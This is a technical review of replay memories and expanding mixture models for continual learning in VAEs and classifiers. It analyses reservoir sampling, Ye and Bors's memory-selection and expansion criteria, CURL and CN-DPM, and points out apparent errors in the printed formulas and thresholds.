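A memory that always stores the new image and evicts a random old one keeps far fewer early images than reservoir sampling does. With $m$ slots, an image survives $k$ further arrivals with probability of about $e^{-k/m}$. With 3,000 slots and 6,000 images per digit, about 86% of the final memory would come from the last digit and 12% from the one before it. Ye and Bors describe the random baseline in their 2022 experiments as a memory that "randomly removes samples when it reaches the maximum memory size", which fits either procedure.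 If they always admitted new images, their baseline was much weaker than reservoir sampling.

Chaudhry and colleagues found reservoir sampling the best of their selection methods except when the memory held fewer than three images per class, because it then tended to lose some early classes altogether. With $C$ equally common classes, the chance that a memory of $m$ images has none from a given class is about $(1-1/C)^m$. In one of their experiments, the memory had 85 slots for 85 classes, which makes the chance 37%. With three slots per class, it falls to 5%.

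Methods that reserve part of the memory for each class did better in this range. On CIFAR-100 with one image per class, the best of them beat reservoir sampling by 3.5 points. Chaudhry and colleagues proposed starting with reservoir sampling and switching to reserved memory when few stored images of some classes remain. All of these methods need class labels, so on an unlabelled stream a program has to group the images by their content.

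### Replaying the images most at risk

Reservoir sampling determines which images are stored, and most methods then pick from them at random for replay. In *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) pointed out that picking at random wastes effort, because training on a new batch may not harm the model's performance on some old images and may even improve it. It therefore makes sense to replay the images on which the next update would reduce performance most.

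Their program first calculates the weights $\theta^v$ that would result from training on the new batch alone. It then draws some candidates at random from the memory and gives each one the score

$$s(x)=\ell_{\theta^v}(x)-\ell_\theta(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single image. The images with the highest scores join the new batch for the real update, which starts again from the original weights $\theta$. A variant replaces $\ell_\theta(x)$ with the lowest loss recorded for the image so far, if that is lower, and so also finds images that earlier updates have damaged. To a first approximation, the score is high when the gradient for the stored image opposes the gradient for the new batch, which is the condition for forgetting in the expansion given earlier.

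On the MNIST streams, each batch had ten new images, and maximally interfered retrieval selected ten of 50 candidates for replay. It achieved higher accuracy and less forgetting than random replay from the same reservoir, but the advantage seems modest. In the published classifier results that Ye and Bors collected in 2022, it scored 93.20% on Split MNIST, against 92.16% for reservoir sampling with random replay. The scores were 42.80% and 42.48% on CIFAR-10, and 20.00% and 19.57% on CIFAR-100. Both CIFAR differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

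For a VAE, the loss in the score is the negative ELBO, so the method does not need labels. Aljundi and colleagues searched among images that the VAE could generate rather than among stored images. The search starts from the latent codes of the new batch and takes a few gradient steps towards codes whose decoded images would lose the most ELBO. A penalty keeps the codes apart so that the search doesn't return several versions of the same image. The VAE then trains on the decoded images together with the new batch. This is generative replay with a targeted choice of images, so the replayed images contain the VAE's errors.

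They considered generating CIFAR10 images in this way an open problem. As a compromise for harder data, they proposed compressing each image with an autoencoder trained in advance and storing the codes in memory. The method searches the latent space for the codes most at risk of being forgotten, then retrieves the nearest stored codes for replay. The same amount of memory holds more images, and every replayed image comes from a real one, but the autoencoder needs training data before the stream begins.

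### Online Cooperative Memorization

Ye and Bors's Online Cooperative Memorization (2022) changed how to choose which images to keep. It divides the memory into a short-term and a long-term store and moves images between them in three stages.

In the learning stage, each new batch of 64 images enters the short-term memory, and the VAE trains on everything in both memories. This stage repeats until the short-term memory reaches its limit of about 500 images, which takes eight batches.

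The evaluation stage compares every image in the short-term memory with every image in the long-term memory. The encoder maps each image $x$ to a latent vector $z$, and the similarity of two images is a Gaussian function of the distance between their vectors:

$$K(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\alpha^2}\Big),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

Images with identical vectors have similarity 1. With the scale $\alpha$ set to 10, similarity falls to $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ at a distance of 10 and $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ at a distance of 20. The scale determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Appendix for Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization* reports that 10 gave the best result of seven values between 5 and 100 on Split MNIST. This is a better reason for choosing 10 than the one Ye and Bors give, which is that it keeps the output between 0 and 1, because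 any scale would do that.

In the selection stage, the program averages each short-term image's similarity to all the long-term images. It selects images by comparing this average with a threshold $\lambda$ and copies them into the long-term memory. It then empties the short-term memory, discarding the images it did not select. On every stream where Ye and Bors compared the two, a single VAE with this memory scored better than one with their random memory.

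They argue that the short-term memory supplies "future information", because the program judges an image only after later ones have arrived. Selecting images only once every eight batches also saves computation. To support their argument, they found that a short-term memory of only 300 images gave worse results. But the score compares an image only with the long-term memory, not with other images in the short-term memory, so later images can affect it only through the encoder. If 500 nearly identical images arrive when the long-term memory holds only images of zeros, all 500 get about the same score, and the program keeps either all or none of them.

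### Which images the selection rule admits

Ye and Bors write that they want images "very different from those already stored". Their printed rule would instead fill the memory with images similar to those it already holds, because it stores an image when its average similarity to them is greater than $\lambda$. Suppose the long-term memory holds only images of the digit 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A new 0 at a distance of 5 from all of them has an average similarity of 0.88, so the rule stores it. The first image of a 1, at a distance of 20, has an average similarity of 0.14, so the rule discards it.

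The pseudocode in *Appendix for Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization* contains the same inequality, but two variants in the supplement match the stated aim. The ImageNet variant adds only the image farthest from the long-term memory. The other variant uses the cosine of the angle between latent vectors and reverses the inequality. Ye and Bors explain that a small cosine means the images are far apart. A small value of the Gaussian kernel also means the images are far apart.

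The README that Ye and Bors published with their code mentions an "information diversity selection criterion" but does not give the inequality. In their Split MNIST results, however, raising the threshold $\lambda$ made the long-term memory smaller, as would happen if the program stored images above the threshold. If it stored those below, a higher threshold would admit more images. Ye and Bors therefore probably used the printed inequality in their experiments.

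The explanation may lie in how the program calculates similarity. To speed up the calculation, Ye and Bors give a matrix formula that is supposed to be equivalent to the kernel, and their pseudocode uses it. For a single pair of images it amounts to

$$S(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\frac{(z\cdot z')^2}{2\alpha^2}\Big).$$

This formula squares the inner product of the two vectors instead of the distance between them. For vectors of length 10, the two formulas give very different values:

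| Pair of latent vectors | Distance | Gaussian kernel | Matrix formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 1 | Almost 0 |
| At right angles | 14.1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Opposite | 20 | 0.14 | Almost 0 |

With the matrix formula, identical images score almost 0, and unrelated images, whose vectors tend to be nearly at right angles, score close to 1. Storing images that score above the threshold therefore selects unfamiliar ones, as Ye and Bors intended. If their program followed the pseudocode literally, the two mistakes largely cancelled out. This would also explain why they described the MNIST images in the long-term memory as diverse. This is an inference from the printed formulas and the ablation, which the source code would confirm or refute.

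Even with the inequality corrected, average similarity is a poor test for duplicates. Suppose the memory holds the same number of images of each digit, and a new image lies at a distance of 5 from the stored images of its own digit and 20 from all the others. Its average similarity under the Gaussian kernel is 0.88 with one digit in the memory, 0.51 with two, 0.38 with three and 0.21 with ten. A program that stored every image scoring below 0.5 would therefore store this near-duplicate once the memory held three digits. Comparing the new image only with its most similar stored image would avoid this.

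The threshold also needs care. Ye and Bors recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5, but their supplement gives 0.6 as the optimal setting.

### Memories organised in groups

In two 2024 papers, Ye and Bors sorted stored images into clusters of limited size, so that common kinds of image could not crowd out rare ones. This gives the memory some of the balance that other methods get from class labels.

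*Online Task-Free Continual Generative and Discriminative Learning via Dynamic Cluster Memory* (Ye and Bors, 2024) introduced the Dynamic Cluster Memory, which stores images in clusters of up to 128. Each cluster's prototype is the image with the smallest total distance to the others in the cluster. A new image joins the cluster with the nearest prototype, or starts a new cluster if it is far from every prototype. When there are too many clusters, the program finds the two most similar and is meant to delete the one closer to the remaining clusters. One version measures distance by the squared difference between pixels. The other adds noise to both images and compares the resulting Gaussian distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

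*Task-Free Continual Generation and Representation Learning via Dynamic Expansionable Memory Cluster* (Ye and Bors, 2024) describes the second 2024 memory, which has a temporary store and clusters of 64 images. When the temporary store is full, the program uses the encoder to compare the distribution of its latent codes with that of each cluster. If it differs enough from all of them, the program creates a new cluster. It fills the cluster with the images that have the highest loss, on the grounds that the model is most likely to forget them, and then empties the temporary store.

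This paper also compares the cluster memory with a reservoir, using the same model and the same overall limit of 2,500 images. The model combines a VAE with a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. Over four split datasets, its generated images had an average FID of 55.21 with the cluster memory and 75.07 with the reservoir. On a stream that joined MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR10, the averages were 156.64 and 172.78. But on the CIFAR10 images the reservoir did much better, with an FID of 65.05 against 87.17 for the cluster memory.

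### Dynamic Expansionable Memory Distribution

Ye and Bors describe the newest memory in this line of work in *Online Task-Free Continual Learning via Dynamic Expansionable Memory Distribution* (CVPR 2025). It has a short-term memory and an expandable long-term memory made up of groups of images. A network $f$ converts each image into a feature vector, and the method models each group as a Gaussian distribution with the mean $\mu$ and covariance of its feature vectors.

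The first images to arrive form the first group. From then on, the program compares new images with the group means by their cosine distance,

$$d(x,\mu)=1-\frac{f(x)\cdot\mu}{\|f(x)\|\,\|\mu\|}.$$

The distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. For Split MNIST, Ye and Bors set the threshold for a new group at 0.053, which corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. An image whose features are 10 degrees from the nearest mean has a distance of 0.015 and counts as familiar, while one at 30 degrees has a distance of 0.134 and counts as new. A new group starts with one image. Its initial mean is that image's feature vector, and its initial covariance is the identity matrix.

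As printed, the test takes the smallest distance over the whole batch as well as over all the groups, so a single familiar image can prevent a new group from forming. This hardly matters when one class stops abruptly and another begins, because at most one batch contains both, but it matters more when the change is gradual. If 5% of the images still come from an old class, only about one in 27 batches of 64 images contains none of them.

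When a batch fails the test, the program assigns each of its images to the group with the nearest mean. If that group is full, the image goes into the short-term memory. The short-term memory takes up whatever space the groups don't use, which is most of it at first and less as groups are added. When the whole memory is full, the program deletes short-term images. According to the paper's text, it deletes the oldest, but in the pseudocode it picks one at random. Deleting the oldest would leave only images from the last few batches, while random deletion would leave images from more batches but fewer from each.

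Each group stores images until it is full and never replaces them. If images of one kind arrive in random order, the first few are as good as a random sample. But if their appearance gradually changes, the group will contain only early examples, whereas a reservoir would keep adding newer ones.

The program deletes whole groups once the memory is full and no short-term images remain. It measures the distance between two groups by the symmetric KL divergence of their Gaussian distributions. From the closest pair, it deletes the group with the smaller total distance to all the other groups. For example, three groups might have one-dimensional features with means at 0, 1 and 5, each with a variance of 1. The symmetric divergence is then the squared difference between the means, so the groups at 0 and 1 are closest. The total is $1+25=26$ for the group at 0 and $1+16=17$ for the group at 1, so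 the program deletes the group at 1.

This rule tends to keep groups at the edge of the data over those in the middle, and it deletes all of a group's images at once. The divergence also requires inverting each covariance matrix, which is impossible when a group has fewer images than feature dimensions. The program must then adjust the matrix, but the main text does not describe how.

Ye and Bors support the design with a lower bound on the log-likelihood of past data, similar to the Online ELBO. They conclude that the groups should be very different, but the bound contains no term for the distance between groups.

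Storing images in groups also requires the program to detect changes in the data, which a reservoir does not. Mistakes in detection do limited damage. If the program misses a new class, some images from that class can still enter the nearest group or the short-term memory, and the model trains on them.

### Generated images and ablations

Ye and Bors tested the memory with a limit of 2,000 images and batches of 64. They divided each of the four small datasets into five parts with two classes each. The longer streams join CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, to pictures of chairs or to CACD, another set of faces. The MINI-ImageNet stream has 80 classes of photographs in 16 parts. The table gives the FID of the models' generated images. Its last three columns come from the Dynamic Cluster Memory paper, which uses a diffusion model that learns to turn noise into images step by step.

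| Stream | Memory distributions, 2025 | Clusters by pixel distance, 2024 | Clusters by noised images, 2024 | Reservoir with diffusion model, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 23.62 | 28.57 | 30.63 | 63.26 |
| Split Fashion | 40.16 | 46.65 | 43.38 | 82.23 |
| Split SVHN (house numbers) | 59.42 | 61.52 | 62.61 | 87.22 |
| Split CIFAR10 | 73.27 | 82.74 | 76.58 | 106.18 |
| CelebA and chairs | 38.16 | 40.45 | 82.18 | 183.72 |
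| CelebA and CACD | 45.28 | 67.30 | 48.38 | 103.52 |
| Split MINI-ImageNet | 140.02 | 146.98 | 154.83 | 181.15 |

The 2025 memory has the lowest FID on every stream. It also came first in six tests on higher-resolution faces and four on datasets with unequal classes. Across all 17 comparisons, it beat the better of the two cluster memories by 1 to 7 points. This consistency is unlikely to be pure chance, but the individual leads are small and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs.

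The two cluster memories use measures that rank pairs of images in the same order. Their noised distributions have the same spread for every image, so the exact Jensen–Shannon divergence increases steadily with pixel distance. Yet the FID on CelebA and chairs is 40.45 with one memory and 82.18 with the other, and on CelebA and CACD the second memory has the lower FID. The thresholds, the way the program calculates the divergence, or chance could explain these differences.

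The reservoir column is the most informative comparison for the cluster memories, since the diffusion model and the memory limit are the same, but it is missing from the 2025 paper. The reservoir is about 30 points worse on average over the four small datasets. Better class balance does not explain this gap, because the classes of MNIST, Fashion and CIFAR10 are about the same size and a reservoir of 2,000 images holds around 200 of each. The cluster memories also store fewer images. On Split MNIST, Ye and Bors report good results with six clusters, which hold at most 768 images. They attribute these results to the diversity of the stored images. A model with fewer images to learn may also reproduce them more sharply, which can improve the FID even if the model has learned less about the rest of the class.

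Dividing the memory into groups should help most when some classes are rare. Ye and Bors tested this by cutting every second class to 200 images. On Fashion, that leaves 31,000 images in the stream, and a reservoir of 2,000 would hold about 13 from each rare class and 387 from each common one. A memory with a separate group for each class could keep far more of the rare images. The 2025 memory had an average FID of 51.81, slightly worse than its 49.11 on the full datasets. The cluster memories averaged 54.73 and 58.63. The experiment had no reservoir baseline.

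The two ablations in the main text track the test for new groups on Split MNIST. The program added a group for almost every new category, and the distance it compares with the threshold rose when a new category began. But the plotted distances all lie between about 0.046 and 0.058, so a threshold of 0.053 leaves little room for error in either direction. The ablations show that the program can detect sharp changes in this stream. Because neither removes a part of the method to see how the FID changes, they do not separate the benefit of the groups from that of the deletion rule or the short-term memory.

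### Privacy, capacity and the changing encoder

A replay memory contains exact copies of its training images. If these are medical scans or private photographs, the owner of the system may have no right to keep them after training. The work discussed here justifies replay by its accuracy and its modest storage and computing needs, but does not really address privacy. Storing compressed codes, as Aljundi and colleagues proposed, saves space, but a decoder can turn the codes back into recognisable images. One advantage of replay is that stored images are easier to find and delete than anything a model has absorbed into its weights, but this does not help when the rules forbid storing the images at all.

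The capacity objection is that a fixed number of slots has to represent an ever longer past. Some evidence against it comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), a system trained on 900 million frames performed well with reservoirs of 450, 50 and 5 million frames. Only the smallest, which held about one frame in 200, led to slightly more forgetting. Even that reservoir was thousands of times larger than the memories in the VAE experiments. On ImageNet, Ye and Bors limited the long-term memory to 2,048 images for 1,000 classes, or about two per class, while accuracy in the classifier experiments of Chaudhry and colleagues was still rising at 13 images per class.

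In 2024 and 2025, Ye and Bors developed an approach that deletes similar groups of stored images. This helps as long as some groups are redundant, but when every group is distinct, the program has to discard past images that differ from those it keeps.

A small memory also makes the model train on the same images many times. With 100 epochs for each batch, an image that entered the long-term memory during the first digit of Split MNIST would be used in training about 84,000 times by the end of the stream. The stored image does not degrade, but the model may learn to reproduce it instead of generating new images of its class.

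The last objection concerns memories that select images using the encoder being trained. The distances between images change as the encoder changes, so a threshold that worked early in the stream may be wrong later. Ye and Bors reply that the encoder has trained on both stores and can therefore judge images from either. Their program also re-encodes all the images at each selection, so it never compares old codes with new ones. But it deletes the images it rejects, so it cannot reverse an earlier decision. In *Appendix for Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization*, they acknowledge that the choice of kernel and its settings limits the model's performance.

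The Dynamic Cluster Memory avoids depending on the current model by comparing images pixel by pixel, so the distances between them stay the same as the model changes. Ye and Bors report that managing the memory takes less than a minute on most datasets. However, pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity. A handwritten 1 shifted a few pixels sideways can be closer to another digit than to the original. Maximally interfered retrieval depends on the current model by design, because its score predicts how the next update will affect that model.

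Whether the distances in the 2025 memory stay stable depends on the network that computes the features, which the main text does not identify. A fixed, pretrained network would keep them stable but bring in knowledge from outside the stream. If the model being trained computes the features, the group means go out of date unless the program recalculates them.

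## Adding components and freezing the old ones

The ELBO of an old image can fall only if the weights that compute it change. With a replay memory, those weights keep changing, but an expanding mixture freezes its old components, so later batches cannot overwrite what they learned. In the two-value example, one component could learn the 0s and another the 4s. The first component's ELBO on the 0s would stay at −0.57 however many 4s arrived afterwards, whereas the single VAE's ELBO on the 0s fell to −16.57 when it learned to output only 4.

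Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, also argue that it is hard to choose the size of a fixed network because nobody knows in advance how varied the stream will be. A network that is too small cannot learn everything, and one that is too large wastes resources. A mixture can start small and grow with the data.

Without task labels, a program has to infer when to add a component and which one to use for each image.

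### CURL: new clusters in a shared VAE

*Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Rao, Visin and colleagues, 2019) introduced CURL, a VAE that organizes its latent space into clusters and can add new ones. To generate an image, the model picks a cluster $y$, draws a code $z$ from that cluster's Gaussian, and decodes it with a decoder that all clusters share. The encoder has shared layers followed by one output that estimates the cluster, $q(y|x)$, and a separate output for each cluster that gives the distribution of $z$.

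During training, every image with an ELBO below −200 goes into a buffer of badly modelled images. When the buffer reaches a set size, the program finds the cluster that best matches its contents, copies that cluster's parameters to create a new cluster, and tunes the copy on the buffered images. No other cluster can be added for the next 100 steps, so the model has time to learn the new images before they can count as badly modelled. Each new cluster adds about 10,000 parameters to the 2.5 million that all clusters share.

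CURL grows but freezes almost nothing, so new data can still damage the shared encoder and decoder. To limit this, it also trains on images generated by an earlier snapshot of itself. Rao and colleagues tested CURL on MNIST, one digit at a time. They labelled each cluster with its most common digit and counted how many test images fell in a cluster with the right label. Accuracy was 45% without this replay, 58% when the model took a new snapshot before each expansion, and 78% when it took snapshots at the true boundaries between digits, which are unknown in an unlabelled stream. A model that grew to 25 clusters also did better than one that started with 25, reaching 77% against 51%.

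The contents of the buffers show what triggers the addition of new clusters. Often, the first new cluster for a digit appeared when that digit arrived, and a second collected unusual examples of it, such as "curly twos". Some buffers contained several digits because no single digit had enough outliers to fill a buffer.

### CN-DPM: components as clusters

Lee and colleagues gave each component its own VAE. Their method, the Continual Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture (CN-DPM), takes its assignment rule from a clustering model with no preset number of clusters. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021), a survey, counts it among the first growing architectures that need no task identity. With $K$ components, the rule divides responsibility for an unlabelled image $x$ as follows:

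$$\rho_k \propto \begin{cases} N_k\,p_k(x) & \text{for an existing component } k\le K,\\ \alpha\,p_0(x) & \text{for a new component, } k=K+1.\end{cases}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of images that component $k$ has received so far, $p_k(x)$ is the probability its VAE assigns to image $x$, and $p_0(x)$ is the probability under a VAE with random weights. The constant $\alpha$ controls how readily the mixture adds components. For labelled data, each component also has a classifier, and the rule multiplies $p_k(x)$ by the classifier's probability for the correct label.

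If an existing component has the largest share, the existing components train on the image in proportion to their shares. Otherwise the image goes into a short-term memory. Once the memory holds 500 or 1,000 images, depending on the experiment, the program pauses the stream, trains a new component on them until it converges, and empties the memory. Collecting images first prevents a new VAE from overfitting to a single image, but it works only if the collected images belong together, which is a reasonable assumption when neighbouring images in the stream are alike. On a stream such as MFO, which draws randomly from three datasets, the new component would learn a mixture of all three.

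Each older component keeps learning from the images assigned to it, so it is not strictly frozen. Lee and colleagues reduce the learning rate after the initial training, in one experiment to 0.3% of its previous value.

Taking logarithms shows how the rule behaves on images. A new component beats component $k$ when

$$\log p_k(x) < \log\alpha + \log p_0(x) - \log N_k.$$

For Split MNIST classification, Lee and colleagues set $\log\alpha=-400$. A component with 10,000 images has $\log N_k\approx 9$, which hardly matters when log-likelihoods differ by hundreds. In practice the rule is therefore close to CURL's. An image counts as new when its likelihood falls below a threshold, although here the threshold varies with how well an untrained network fits the image.

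The original generative test used Split MNIST in five parts, with one pass through the data. CN-DPM scored 0.2110 bits per pixel, or a log-likelihood of about −115 per image. A single VAE scored −121 with a reservoir of 1,000 images and −153 with no protection against forgetting. CN-DPM also did slightly better than a single VAE that saw the same images once in shuffled order, which scored −117. CN-DPM's mixture had 12 components but no more parameters in total than the single VAE.

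As a classifier, CN-DPM reached 93.23% accuracy on Split MNIST, against 85.69% for a reservoir. It scored 45.21% against 44.00% on Split CIFAR10, and 20.10% against 10.01% on CIFAR-100, where the reservoir had only ten images per class. Protecting old knowledge helps most when the old classes never return. When the CIFAR10 stream went through all its classes ten times, the reservoir reached 51.44% and CN-DPM only 47.10%.

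### Changes in the average ELBO

CURL and CN-DPM score each image separately by its likelihood, which is an imperfect sign of familiarity. A handwritten 1 has few white pixels, so a VAE that has seen only 0s may assign it a higher likelihood than it assigns a badly drawn 0. *CULT* (2022) instead detects new environments by how typical the data are, using a measure similar to one in VASE, an earlier VAE method. Ye and Bors argued that likelihood tests also fail to account for overlap between components, so several components may learn nearly the same thing. Starting in 2022, they proposed a series of other criteria.

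The growing version of Online Cooperative Memorization still uses the ELBO to decide when to add a component. Ye and Bors describe its test as comparing the loss on images already learned with the loss on new ones. For example, if the average ELBO is −110 on the memory and −150 on a new batch, the gap is 40, so the program adds a component if the threshold is 30 but not if it is 500. With a threshold of 500, it would rarely add one on black-and-white MNIST images, because even a model that gave every pixel a probability of one half would score −543, only 433 below the score on the memory.

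Their formula makes a different comparison, however:

$$|R_i-R_{\text{last}}|>\lambda_2.$$

$R_i$ is the average ELBO over every image in both memories and every component in the mixture, and $R_{\text{last}}$ is its previous value. If the memories hold 1,000 images with an ELBO of −110, adding 500 new images at −150 lowers the average to about −123. This change of 13 no longer exceeds a threshold of 30.

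Averaging over components weakens the signal further. Suppose a mixture has ten components and only one fits the current data, with an ELBO of −110, while the others score −300. If the data change completely and that component also drops to −300, the average falls by only 19. The same threshold therefore becomes harder to reach as the mixture grows. Because the test uses the absolute value of the change, a rapid improvement early in training, such as from −150 to −110, would also wrongly add a component.

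### Statistical dependence

*Learning an Evolved Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Ye and Bors, 2022) replaces the ELBO with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures the statistical dependence between two variables observed in pairs. With kernels $k$ and $l$ that measure similarity within each set of codes, it is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z_1')\,l(z_2,z_2')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z_1')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(z_2,z_2')]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z_1')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(z_2,z_2')]\big].$$

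In the last term, the inner averages are over $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, and the outer average is over the pair $(z_1,z_2)$. For each older component, $z_1$ is the latent code of an image that the component generated, and $z_2$ is the latent code of an image in memory. When the memory is full, the program calculates HSIC for every older component and adds a new component if the smallest value exceeds a threshold $\lambda$.

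The inequality in this rule seems to be printed in reverse. A high HSIC means strong dependence, so the mixture would grow when the memory is related to what every component has already learned. In the ablation, raising $\lambda$ produced more components, which also fits the reverse inequality and not the printed one. The selection rule for the long-term memory had the same kind of discrepancy.

Reversing the inequality would leave a more basic problem, because HSIC measures dependence rather than the distance between distributions. The paper assumes a joint distribution over generated and stored images, but these images have no natural pairing and the paper doesn't explain how to form the pairs. If the program pairs them at random, the codes are independent and HSIC is close to zero, even when both sets come from the same distribution.

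### Distances between components

Three further methods compare the component being trained with each of the older ones. Once it differs enough from all of them, the program freezes it and starts a new one, even if the data haven't changed. Suppose component 1 has learned the 0s and component 2 is learning the 1s. As soon as component 2 is far enough from component 1, the program freezes it and starts component 3, although the stream is still delivering 1s. Component 3 therefore learns 1s at first and stays close to component 2 until the 2s arrive.

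*Task-Free Continual Learning via Online Discrepancy Distance Learning* (Ye and Bors, 2022) applies this idea to classifiers, each paired with a VAE. An extra component, the evaluator, trains on the current memory. For each frozen component $j$, with classifier $h_j$, the program estimates the discrepancy distance from the evaluator's classifier $h_e$:

$$d_j=\Big|\mathbb{E}_{G_j}\big[\ell(h_j(x),h_e(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\ell(h_j(x),h_e(x))\big]\Big|.$$

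The first average is the classifiers' disagreement on images from component $j$'s VAE, which stand in for its deleted training data. The second is their disagreement on the current memory. If the smallest $d_j$ reaches the threshold, the evaluator becomes a permanent component and a new evaluator takes its place.

The true discrepancy distance takes the largest difference over all pairs of classifiers, but this estimate uses only one pair, so it can miss an obvious change. Suppose $h_j$ was trained only on the digits 0 and 1, and $h_e$ only on 2 and 3. They disagree on every image in both sets. If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for each disagreement, $d_j=|1-1|=0$, although the two sets share no digits. The paper's theory assumes a loss between 0 and 1, which would also keep $d_j$ at or below 1. Since Ye and Bors use thresholds of 1.2 and 1.5 in two experiments, their program must measure disagreement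 on another scale.

Ye and Bors, in *Wasserstein Expansible Variational Autoencoder for Discriminative and Generative Continual Learning*, compare the images that the components generate and need no labels. At each check $t$, the program finds the smallest transport cost $w_t$ between the current component's images and those of any older component. It adds a component when the average since the last expansion is large enough:

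$$\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s>\lambda.$$

The average keeps a few outliers from triggering an expansion, but it also delays the response. If the distance is 10 for 90 checks and then jumps to 100, the average passes a threshold of $\lambda=40$ only after 46 more checks. At one check per batch of 64, that is halfway through the next MNIST digit. An average over a short sliding window would respond sooner.

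Ye and Bors (2023), in *Lifelong Variational Autoencoder via Online Adversarial Expansion Strategy*, use a generative adversarial network to compare the components. A generator and a discriminator $D$ train on the memory alongside the current VAE. The program then feeds the discriminator 128 images $x'_i$ from an older component and 128 images $x_i$ from the current one, and calculates

$$C=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}|D(x'_i)-D(x_i)|.$$

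The mixture adds a component if the smallest $C$ over all older components reaches the threshold $\beta$. Because the formula takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, $C$ is positive even for identical components. If the discriminator's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the scores of two independent images from the same component differ by about 3.4 on average. That exceeds the threshold of 3 that Ye and Bors use on Split Fashion. Taking the difference between the average scores would avoid this problem.

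The thresholds in these methods have no common scale:

| Method | Quantity that triggers growth | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CURL | ELBO of single images | −200 |
| CN-DPM | Likelihood of single images, relative to an untrained VAE | $\log\alpha=-400$ on Split MNIST |
| Online Cooperative Memorization | Change in average ELBO | Tuned by ablation |
| Evolved mixture model | HSIC between latent codes | Tuned by ablation |
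| Online Discrepancy Distance Learning | Difference in classifier disagreement | 0 to 4 |
| Wasserstein Expansible VAE | Average transport cost between generated images | 40 to 100 |
| Online Adversarial Expansion Strategy | Difference in discriminator scores | 0 to 20, with 3 to 4.2 in the likelihood tests |

The thresholds also don't carry over easily from one dataset to another, because the ELBO and the transport cost both depend on the number of pixels and on how varied the images are. On Split Fashion, single VAEs with a memory get scores of about −250 to −280, so CURL's threshold of −200 would mark most clothing images as badly modelled even after training.

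Ye and Bors argue that their criteria, unlike those of CURL and CN-DPM, have theoretical guarantees. For the Wasserstein method, the guarantee is Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper applied to a whole mixture. It therefore has the same error as that theorem, and even a corrected upper bound on the ELBO could not guarantee good performance. Experiments would be more persuasive, but the main experiments in these papers compare complete methods and do not test whether a criterion works better than adding the same number of components at regular intervals.

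### Choosing a component at test time

After training, the model must choose a component for each test image. CURL uses the encoder's estimate $q(y|x)$. Lee and colleagues object that a single network making this choice is itself a classifier trained on the stream, so it can forget. CN-DPM computes the image's likelihood $p_k(x)$ under every VAE and weights the classifiers by $N_k\,p_k(x)$. The Wasserstein Expansible VAE uses only the component with the highest ELBO. Both of these methods run every test image through every component, so computation at test time grows with the number of components.

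When a system chooses the wrong component for an input, the error can look like forgetting. On Split CIFAR10, Lee and colleagues measured each component's classifier on its own classes just after training and again at the end of the stream. Average accuracy was 88.20% both times, so the classifiers had not forgotten. But the VAEs, which choose the component, chose correctly for only 48.18% of the images, and the whole system's accuracy was 45.21%. On CIFAR-100, the classifiers' accuracy barely changed, from 55.42% to 55.24%, while the VAEs chose correctly for 31.14% of the images.

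At the start of the stream there is only one component, so the choice is always right. Each new component adds another way to choose wrongly, so accuracy on the early classes falls even though their classifiers are as good as before. A measure that compares early and final accuracy, such as the one Wang and colleagues define, would count this fall as forgetting. Better density estimates would help, while replaying old images to the classifiers would do little. Lee and colleagues call choosing components the main bottleneck of their method.

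Ye and Bors include this error in their theory. Their bound for an ideal mixture assumes that the best component handles each batch. Choosing the component by likelihood instead adds the difference between the best component's bound and the chosen one's.

Likelihood tests do not reveal when a program picks the wrong component. If the program picks the component with the highest ELBO and then reports that ELBO, a wrong component is chosen only when it scores higher than the right one. The choice may still spoil a reconstruction or a predicted label, but it cannot lower the score. Taking the best of $K$ models for each image slightly raises the score, because the result is not a valid probability distribution. A mixture with equal weights would score lower by at most $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three components and 3.4 for 30. That is small compared with the differences of ten or more that many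 of these papers report.

To generate a new image, CN-DPM picks a component at random with probability $N_k/N$, where $N$ is the total number of images, and decodes a code drawn from that component's prior. It weights the components by their counts because they may cover unequal shares of the stream. If one component has learned three digits and another only one, drawing equally from both would produce too many images of the second component's digit.

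### Missed changes and false alarms

Lee and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Split MNIST classification, where the stream has five parts:

| $\log\alpha$ | Average number of components | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −600 | 3.2 | 54.04% | 362,000 |
| −400 | 5.0 | 93.23% | 524,000 |
| 80 | 14.4 | 93.54% | 1,440,000 |

Having too few components lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points, while having nearly three times as many as needed only increased storage. This suggests setting the threshold so that the mixture adds components readily. Detection worked very well with the middle setting. In a longer version of the experiment, CN-DPM reached 93.70% accuracy without task labels and 93.81% when it received them during training.

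But Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that the number of components would match the true number of parts, which was five for this stream and two, five and 20 for three others. Although the program received no task labels, its settings reflected knowledge of the tasks. Lee and colleagues reply that a value tuned on part of the data should suit the rest if new tasks differ from one another to a similar degree, so a value that works for the handwritten letters a to m should also work for n to z. That would not help with a stream that moves from letters to photographs.

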